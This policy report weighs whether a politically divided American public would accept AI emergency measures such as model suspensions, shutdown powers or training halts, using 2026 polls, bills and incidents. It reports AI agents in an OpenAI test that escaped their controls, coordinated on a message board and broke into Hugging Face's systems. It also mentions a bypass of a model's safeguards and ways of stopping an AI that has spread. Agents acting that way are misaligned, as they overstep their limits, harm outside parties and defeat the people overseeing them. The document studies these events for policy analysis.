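# Would a polarized public accept emergency measures after a serious AI incident?

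## What would emergency measures ask of people, and what counts as accepting them?

An emergency measure is a restrictive, usually temporary order that a government issues quickly in response to an incident. For example, governments have closed schools during epidemics and grounded aircraft after crashes. In artificial intelligence (AI), such orders would likely target frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time, and AI agents, which act on computers to carry out multi-step tasks. One possible trigger is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and is hard to stop.

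Until 2026 these orders existed mainly in scenarios. On 12 June that year, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In July its competitor OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to create a shutdown power, meaning legal authority to order a developer or operator to throttle, suspend or switch off an AI system (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

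Even with a working switch, voters, businesses and legislators have to put up with such an order. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, they divide by party on many issues. How much that division matters depends on what the order requires, and of whom.

### Four levels of measure

The narrowest measure is an order to one developer to suspend specific models. The June order applied only to Anthropic, which received the letter at 5:21 p.m. (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026) and announced the same day that it was removing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its other models kept running. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so a ban on foreigners became a ban on all users.

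The suspension had little effect on ordinary people. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been released to the public only three days earlier. Forrester, a market research firm, judged in *Total Recall*, its advice to business customers, that most companies had not yet built the model into their products and so probably lost little. A suspension a year after release could be much more disruptive.

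Users can hardly evade an order like this, because the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, but they can switch to other models. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, people could still use other models to find those flaws after the order took Fable 5 away.

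Withdrawing a widely used AI service would affect many more people, even if the order goes to a single company. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Losing it would be an inconvenience for most of them and would interrupt work for some, though most US employees don't use AI regularly in their jobs. Gallup (2026) found in August that 16% used it daily at work and 32% at least a few times a week. The share reaches 53% only when it includes people who use it a few times a year.

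About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That share understates how widely AI is used, because large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Withdrawing AI services would therefore disrupt big employers and knowledge-intensive industries most. These surveys count AI of every kind, so they give an upper limit on what losing one service would disrupt. They also measure use, which is a poor guide to dependence. An office that drafts letters with a chatbot can go back to writing them by hand, but a company that runs its customer service on one may have no staff left to answer the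 phone.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was evidently written with such damage in mind. Its measures range from throttling a system to shutting it down, and include moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A company under an order would have to tell its users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. Few companies would receive one, because the bill covers only systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and firms that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

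Those thresholds also leave ways to avoid the measures. Customers of a withdrawn service can move to a competitor, or to a model whose weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) anyone may download. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or similar channel, so a private copy on someone's own machines would seem to fall outside it. Partial evasion may be tolerable if the danger comes from one faulty system, but much less so if it comes from what any system of that strength can do.

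A halt to frontier training would not disrupt today's AI services. Training is the long computation that produces a new model, and only a few developers do it at the frontier, in data centres with very large clusters of specialised chips. A limit on the clusters would also affect data-centre owners and cloud companies, and could slow existing services, which run on the same kind of hardware.

Construction workers would probably be the first to notice a halt. Lichtenberg's article compares 319,000 construction jobs linked to data centres with 208,000 layoffs that employers have blamed on AI. CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Goldman Sachs research, adds that the construction figure is an excess over the normal trend and may shrink as projects finish, and that AI-related capital spending should pass $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. The two job counts measure different things,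 so the difference between them isn't meaningful. They still matter politically, because a halt would take wages from identifiable people in identifiable towns, while the accident it prevented would remain hypothetical.

Large clusters are hard to hide, but one country's order applies only within its borders, and developers or chips can move. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore says that in an emergency a government would need to know, among other things, where chips are and what they are computing.

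Restrictions that directly affect the public come into consideration when a dangerous AI system is no longer in one place. According to the same paper, shutting down AI that runs only in data centres is relatively simple. For AI that has spread further, the paper suggests drastic measures, including cutting parts of the electrical grid, but leaves open whether they would work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the difference between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. By then, other machines and organisations may be carrying on the process. Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, has examined three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world: a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and specialised AI sent to fight the first one.

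A network shutdown hurts everyone. People lose card payments, remote work and much of their contact with one another, and hospitals lose systems they rely on. Whether everyone must also obey depends on the form of the order. If network operators cut the connection, households have nothing to decide. If the government instead asks people to unplug devices or delete an AI agent from their computers, it needs millions of them to cooperate. Evasion is a serious problem in both cases. The internet has so many cables and so much redundancy that disconnecting it could prove practically impossible, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a summary of Vermeer's work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) holds that responders must remove a runaway system's capacity to operate both globally and locally, which suggests that a few regions that stayed connected could undo the efforts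 of all the others.

### Four meanings of acceptance

A prediction that the public would "accept" a shutdown may refer to any of four things. Approval means that people tell pollsters they support it. Compliance means that they do what the order requires, whatever they think of it. Authorisation means that a legislature grants the power and courts let the order stand. Persistence means that the measure lasts for months if it has to, through mounting costs and perhaps an election.

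A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another. Compliance with the June order was immediate and went beyond what the government had asked for, but the order's authorisation was doubtful throughout. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis; the most likely basis was the Commerce Department's export-control law, which the department had never before used so broadly. Other agencies did not review the order before it went out. An official told a House committee in July that the law required no such review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic obeyed but objected that the government should block models only through a transparent process set out in statute. OpenAI held back a new model the same month, under protest, after only a request, according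 to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machinery.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults that began on 18 June, while the models were offline. About 81% said the government should have authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That question assumed a risk had been found, but in the actual case that finding was in dispute. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, a smaller share, 49%, chose the government, and 15% chose the companies.

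The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, once Anthropic had trained a new filter against the bypass. We therefore don't know whether customers, Congress or the courts would have tolerated the controls for six months.

### Terms for a divided public

Political scientists distinguish issue polarization from affective polarization. Issue polarization means that parties, or their voters, hold opposed views on a policy question. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the policy question. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) points out that a person can feel strongly about an issue without resenting opponents, or resent them while holding a moderate view.

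Affective polarization is the more worrying of the two for emergency measures because it can create disagreement where there was none. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) describes how hostility leads some people to adopt a position because the other side rejects it, which is how wearing a mask became a partisan issue in the United States. Attention can have a similar effect. In the formal model of *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), an electorate that largely agrees on one issue and splits on another becomes more polarized as the divisive issue grows more prominent. If an AI shutdown turned into an argument about presidential power, voters might divide over it even while their opinions of AI remained similar.

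The usual yardstick is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on one measure. In the Verasight survey, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans backed the authority to block a risky system, a gap of 3 points. The margin of error was 2.8 points for the whole sample and must be wider for each party alone, so the true gap could be zero.

Gaps can open quickly after an elite cue, which is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about what followers should think. Verasight included a small experiment on this in its survey. It asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a randomly chosen part of the sample that the proposal came from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Republican support for the same policy was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

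By contrast, a rally effect briefly raises support for leaders or institutions at the start of a crisis. Polls from the first days may measure little besides this effect, so they are weak evidence of whether support will last.

### Why a shutdown is not a lockdown

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a rich body of research on how partisans respond to emergency orders, but the results are hard to apply directly to AI, mainly because the number of people who have to act is so different. Lockdowns worked only if millions of people changed their daily behaviour, staying at home and away from relatives, mostly where no official could see them, so each person could quietly disobey. In June 2026, the staff of one company carried out the suspension order, and a user who detested the administration had nothing to disobey. So even if one party's voters kept fewer of the pandemic rules, it does not follow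 that they would undermine the suspension of a model, because they would have no means of keeping it switched on.

A lockdown can work even if many people defy it, but an order that binds only one company gets no compliance if that company refuses. The kill-switch bill provides for fines of up to $20 million a day for this reason. Partisan anger would matter indirectly, by encouraging a company to fight in court or by persuading legislators to repeal the power to issue such orders. Pandemic research on approval and persistence is therefore more useful for judging a model suspension than studies of who stayed at home.

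The comparison with lockdowns is stronger for broader measures. When a popular service disappears, millions of users each decide whether to wait or download a substitute. An order to disconnect devices at home would closely resemble a lockdown and would probably be harder to enforce, because a neighbour can see a party in the garden but not a program running on a laptop.

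## What did the Hugging Face breach of 2026 set off?

The closest thing to a real test of how politicians and the public would react began in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, the victim was an outside organization, and governments had more than four months to respond before December. The test is incomplete because nobody was injured and the public lost no services.

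### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were not allowed to contact one another or use the internet, but they found ways to do both. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on difficult tasks then searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for the answers.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

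The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI had not told it whose agents they were. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

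An emergency order could hardly have stopped the breach, because by the time OpenAI's part in it became public, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and OpenAI had begun stopping the test runs. A government could still have acted to prevent a similar one.

The damage was limited. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. In its first disclosure, updated a week later, OpenAI (2026) also listed four accounts on other services that the agents had entered. It later said that the events had not affected its customers' data or the availability of its products, so ChatGPT users had no reason to notice anything that week. Specialists still took the breach seriously. OpenAI first called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and by late August a "warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a larger danger before the worst happens. CBS News' *CEO of AI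 firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented".

### The first weeks

By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). That same day, members of both parties introduced the kill-switch bill in the House, citing the breach as a reason (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

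The restrictions that took effect that summer were OpenAI's own. It deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and barred its researchers from using it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Some research was slowly resuming by 26 August, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A government might have ordered much the same measures, but because OpenAI chose them, they are little evidence of how a company would respond to an order it disagreed with.

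Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for most of what they knew. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without setting a date. It published the report on 26 August, along with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. No US law required OpenAI to reveal this much, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out. A less forthcoming company could have left voters and legislators with a much vaguer account of the incident.

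*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, also dates from July. Its 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The statement is poor evidence of what the breach set off, because it does not mention Hugging Face and its main concern is that AI could soon automate AI research and accelerate beyond human control. It does show that many people in the industry already wanted the option of slowing down.

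### The September call to slow down

In September the argument reached a much wider audience. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, echoed the warning. Then, on 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the industry should slow down.

His main competitors agreed with him the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m., Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement.

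Amodei wanted developers to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, under safety standards coordinated by democratic governments. He also wanted negotiations with China, and warned that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. His proposal was a long-term policy that would not have switched anything off. It also required nothing of people who use AI, so their reaction to it is weak evidence of how they would react to losing a service.

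The breach was only one cause of the call. Amodei cited both AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to slow down, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, also lists the breach among several causes of the shift in public opinion. The others are an Anthropic report about users who tried to get help with research relevant to bioweapons, and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience of AI.

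The timing fits that explanation. More than seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Amodei's essay, which suggests that the first news of the breach was not enough. But the delay is weak evidence, because the full investigations came out only on 26 August.

### Trump's reply

President Donald Trump responded on 13 September, a day after the essay, during a trip to Ireland. His first answer left some room for regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters, but he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never materialise (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His main argument was that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead.

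On Monday 14 September he went much further, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centres. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped fears about AI with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. In a phone call broadcast to a technology conference that day, he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

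For Republican voters this was a strong elite cue, and it came seven weeks before the midterm elections. Democrats were making the issue partisan too. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, had responded to Amodei's essay by asking where Trump was and saying it "looks like he nodded off again". The parties were still not neatly divided over AI, since the Republican senator Josh Hawley chaired the September hearing on rogue agents. But as of 22 September, Trump was still defending his opposition to regulation, according to *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

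Trump rejected a slowdown and new rules, but not the government's power to stop an AI company. In the same round of posts, he boasted of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His government had issued the June order against two of Anthropic's models. At the time, he told an interviewer that the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). A voter who follows Trump could therefore oppose a general slowdown and still support a shutdown that Trump ordered, so opinion about the September call is a poor guide to support for such a shutdown.

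### The courts and the European Commission

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the breach violated the state's law on computer access. The group has asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other parties' systems without permission, and it seeks no money. OpenAI acknowledges that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. Even if the group wins, the injunction would come long after the incident and would not shut down any model.

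The European Commission has moved slowly as well. Its AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August, after the breach, and sent OpenAI a request for information in October. Anthropic received one too, because it had disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

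*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The companies could eventually face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales, but this is far from certain because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could get round the exemption by treating the breaches as failures to assess risk.

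### No government ordered anything off

According to the public record, no government had by early December imposed an emergency measure in response to the breach. The White House monitored the situation, Congress held a hearing and considered bills, and the Commission asked questions.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government cited national security for the June order. It acted on a fear that people could get round the models' safeguards. In July, AI agents had actually attacked another company, but no comparable order followed.

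Several explanations are plausible. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype, so there was no product to withdraw, and OpenAI had already deactivated it. Existing law may also have been poorly suited to the case. Garekar notes that the government had to use export controls in June because the country has no AI-specific safety laws, and those controls suit a model on sale to foreigners better than a test inside an American company. The administration may also have held back because it dislikes regulation, although it had issued the June order. Officials haven't explained their choice, so it would be rash to conclude that they considered a shutdown and feared the public's reaction.

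The breach led to no order, so it offers no evidence about whether people would comply with restrictions that required them to give something up, or whether those restrictions would survive an election. It does suggest that a government may not act while a company appears to be dealing with the problem itself.

The breach caused no physical harm, which further limits the comparison. Deaths or a long blackout would have given the news identifiable victims and could have pushed officials to act within days. They could also have started a fight over whom to blame. We can't tell from the events of 2026 which effect would be stronger, so the mild official response is not a reliable guide to how officials would respond to a disaster.

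### What people thought once they heard about it

Focus groups by the research firm Engagious provide some evidence of how ordinary Americans reacted. The firm tested messages about AI risk on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen to it, and discussion usually follows.

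The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple explanation of why the Hugging Face breach was worrying. The firm reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", with participants no longer seeing the dangers as far-fetched and conservatives becoming "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation. Many were horrified, and some compared the story to films such as *The Terminator*.

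Most participants had not heard of the breach before their session, although American outlets and the German broadcaster DW had reported it in July. DW's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure. If the groups are any guide, an incident can alarm the whole industry without most voters hearing about it, at least for the first few weeks. A government that ordered a shutdown in that period would have to explain the incident as well as the order.

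The groups also reacted to six policies, including a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. Participants supported all six in July, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The breach therefore seems to have changed conservatives' beliefs about the danger more than their views on the kill switch. In both rounds, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

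These results are suggestive at best. Focus groups are small and don't represent the population, and the topline findings include neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the script that worked. It also changed more than one thing between the rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Some of the improvement may come from those changes, or from a month of other news about AI.

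The timing also matters, because the conservatives in these groups heard about the breach from a script that argued for safety rules before Trump, the leader of the Republican Party, had given them a reason to doubt it. The last session took place on 20 August, more than three weeks before he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

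## Which AI restrictions do people support, and do the parties differ?

In national polls, large majorities of Americans want stricter control of AI, and most specific safeguards are about as popular with Republicans as with Democrats. The parties differ more on how dangerous AI is, and much more on how President Trump is handling it. An emergency order would involve all three questions, because a particular president would be imposing a restriction and justifying it with a claim about danger.

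### Off switches, safeguards and bans

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a policy and research firm, ran one of the most detailed polls on restrictions. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, finishing the day before the government's order to Anthropic. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. Support was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. Large majorities also agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI (84%) and that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it (82%).

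The result is good evidence that neither party's voters dislike the idea of a shutdown power, but it is little evidence of how they would react to a particular shutdown. The question left out how the switch would work, as AIPI acknowledges, and also who would decide to use it and on what grounds. A respondent who imagined an engineer at the company using the switch could agree and still object to a president withdrawing ChatGPT.

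AIPI also had respondents choose between pairs of policies. "Safeguards" meant mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. "No regulation" left responsibility for illegal activity with users. The "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved they would be safe. This would come close to halting frontier development, though the question did not mention an AI incident.

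| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Safeguards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |

The first figure in each cell is for the first option, and the remaining respondents were unsure.

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was safeguards. Similarly, 57% would keep out a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would do so if its AI systems had to meet safety requirements. An earlier poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily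 regulated development, so many people must have supported both.

A government that presented a halt as the only alternative to doing nothing might therefore begin with majority support, but it could lose that support once the developer or the other party proposed something milder. A milder option is likely to be available, as it was in June, when Anthropic's new filter gave the government a reason to lift its controls.

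The poll's full results, in *AI Toplines* (2026), include a 17-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who would choose the ban over no regulation, and a 14-point gap on keeping out unregulated data centres. The report, however, describes partisan differences as negligible and puts the widest gap at 11 points, on export controls. The poll had only 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, according to *AI Crosstabs* (2026), so a five-point gap, like the one on the off switch, could easily be chance, but 17 points is too large to dismiss that way. Bans divided the parties more than safeguards did, and the emergency measures in question are closer to bans.

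Republicans were more supportive than Democrats on a few items. For example, 65% of Republicans backed federal testing of advanced models for national security risks, compared with 56% of Democrats. The question described work that the Trump administration was already doing with AI companies. Some Democrats may have been reacting to the administration more than to the testing, although AIPI did not ask why they answered as they did.

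### How far apart the parties are

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, after Trump had rejected a slowdown. It drew the sample at random from a panel designed to represent the whole population, which makes it more reliable than a panel of volunteers. The 64% figure measures unease more than support for a halt, because a person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to stop it.

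The same poll found much less disagreement about goals. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Protecting workers was about as popular. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment. A shutdown would start with more agreement between the parties if voters saw it as protecting human control than if they saw it as helping China.

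Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the parties' own supporters said their side was better equipped (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). The lack of a clearly trusted party may keep AI from becoming a test of party loyalty, but it also means that neither party has much trust to draw on if it has to ask the public for a sacrifice.

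Opinions of Trump's handling of AI policy are far more divided. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary that names no sponsor, reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, immediately after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Among Republicans, 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure, while 4% of Democrats approved. Yet when respondents had to say whether safety or innovation mattered more to them, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. Trump's remarks had evidently not persuaded most Republicans to put innovation first, though some respondents may not have heard them yet.

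The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania had found a similar divide over leaders earlier in the year. It asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, according to the center's summary, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The parties were less divided over AI than over immigration or inflation, where the gaps were about 75 points, but a question that names two politicians still splits them sharply.

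### Is the gap growing?

The Annenberg center asked about 1,300 adults the same question in February–March and again in June–July 2026, and 1,241 people took part in both rounds. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its report of the results, shows that the share of Democrats who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80%, while the Republican share rose from 53% to 58%. The gap between the parties did not grow; it was 24 points in the first round and 22 in the second.

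The gap was large from the start, though, perhaps partly because of the wording. In 2026, asking whether "the government" has done enough is partly asking about a Republican administration, which Republicans have a reason to defend. That could explain why the gap is wider on this question than on most of AIPI's safeguards.

Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas did change between the two rounds, rising from 49% to 61%. It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so attitudes to AI can change within a few months without the parties moving apart.

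Rutgers University did find a partisan change on a different question, whether people were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. The newer survey questioned 5,154 adult volunteers between 5 July and 1 August, according to the university's summary, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. A plausible reason for the switch is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who is friendly to the industry between the two surveys, but the survey cannot confirm this.

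Policy views did not split the same way. In the later Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Many Republicans apparently had confidence in AI but still wanted strict rules.

The case that the parties have started to disagree about AI's dangers depends on comparing different polls. In October 2025, University of Wisconsin researchers asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

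The Wisconsin and YouGov surveys asked different questions, so their gaps of 2 and 24 points don't show that the partisan gap grew. The Wisconsin figure combines two levels of concern, while the YouGov figure counts only people who chose one strong phrase. Republicans may be just as likely as Democrats to see some risk but less likely to call it very serious. The surveys also used different samples.

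Questions about the speed of AI development show a similar pattern. From 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points. These questions are more alike, but different organisations put them to different panels.

Polls can differ so much that they disagree about whether younger or older people are more worried about AI, which makes it risky to compare party gaps across them. In AIPI's poll, 73% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, and in the Wisconsin survey the youngest adults were the most likely to see high risk.

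National averages can't replace results by party, because they can stay stable while the parties move in opposite directions. The Pew Research Center (2026) has used the same wording for several years, and the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Gallup found a larger change on another question. The share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which returned it to about its 2023 level. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence in AI hardly changed, but the party that had been more confident became the less confident one.

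The parties have probably moved apart on how serious the danger is, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. The evidence that they have moved apart on safeguards is much weaker. Both surveys that repeated their questions finished by 1 August, six weeks before Trump attacked the idea of an AI takeover, so they cannot show whether Republican voters came to agree with him. Another round of the Annenberg survey with the same people would be a good test.

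### Left and right in other countries

Survey evidence from seven countries suggests that support for AI regulation need not follow the usual political divisions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In every country, respondents agreed on average that AI requires regulation. How strongly they agreed did not vary significantly with their left-right position or their trust in government.

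The survey also included an experiment in which people chose between two invented proposals at a time. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Ideology did not alter these preferences either. Americans favoured government authorities over firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

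The survey measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. Those questions do not measure loyalty to a party or its leader, which is the main concern in the United States. An American with right-wing economic views who dislikes Trump would count as right-wing in this analysis. The main result also pools seven countries, so a moderate effect in one of them might not show up.

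Perceived risk, unlike ideology, predicted support for regulation, which is a reason to take the YouGov figures seriously despite their limits. If Republicans come to see AI as less dangerous than Democrats do, their support for restrictions may fall even if their views on government stay the same. It had not fallen very far by mid-September, when nearly three-quarters of Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation.

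### Can political messages pull people apart?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to read a statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. One version promised new jobs and higher productivity, another warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and a third gave both sides. A control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on the subject.

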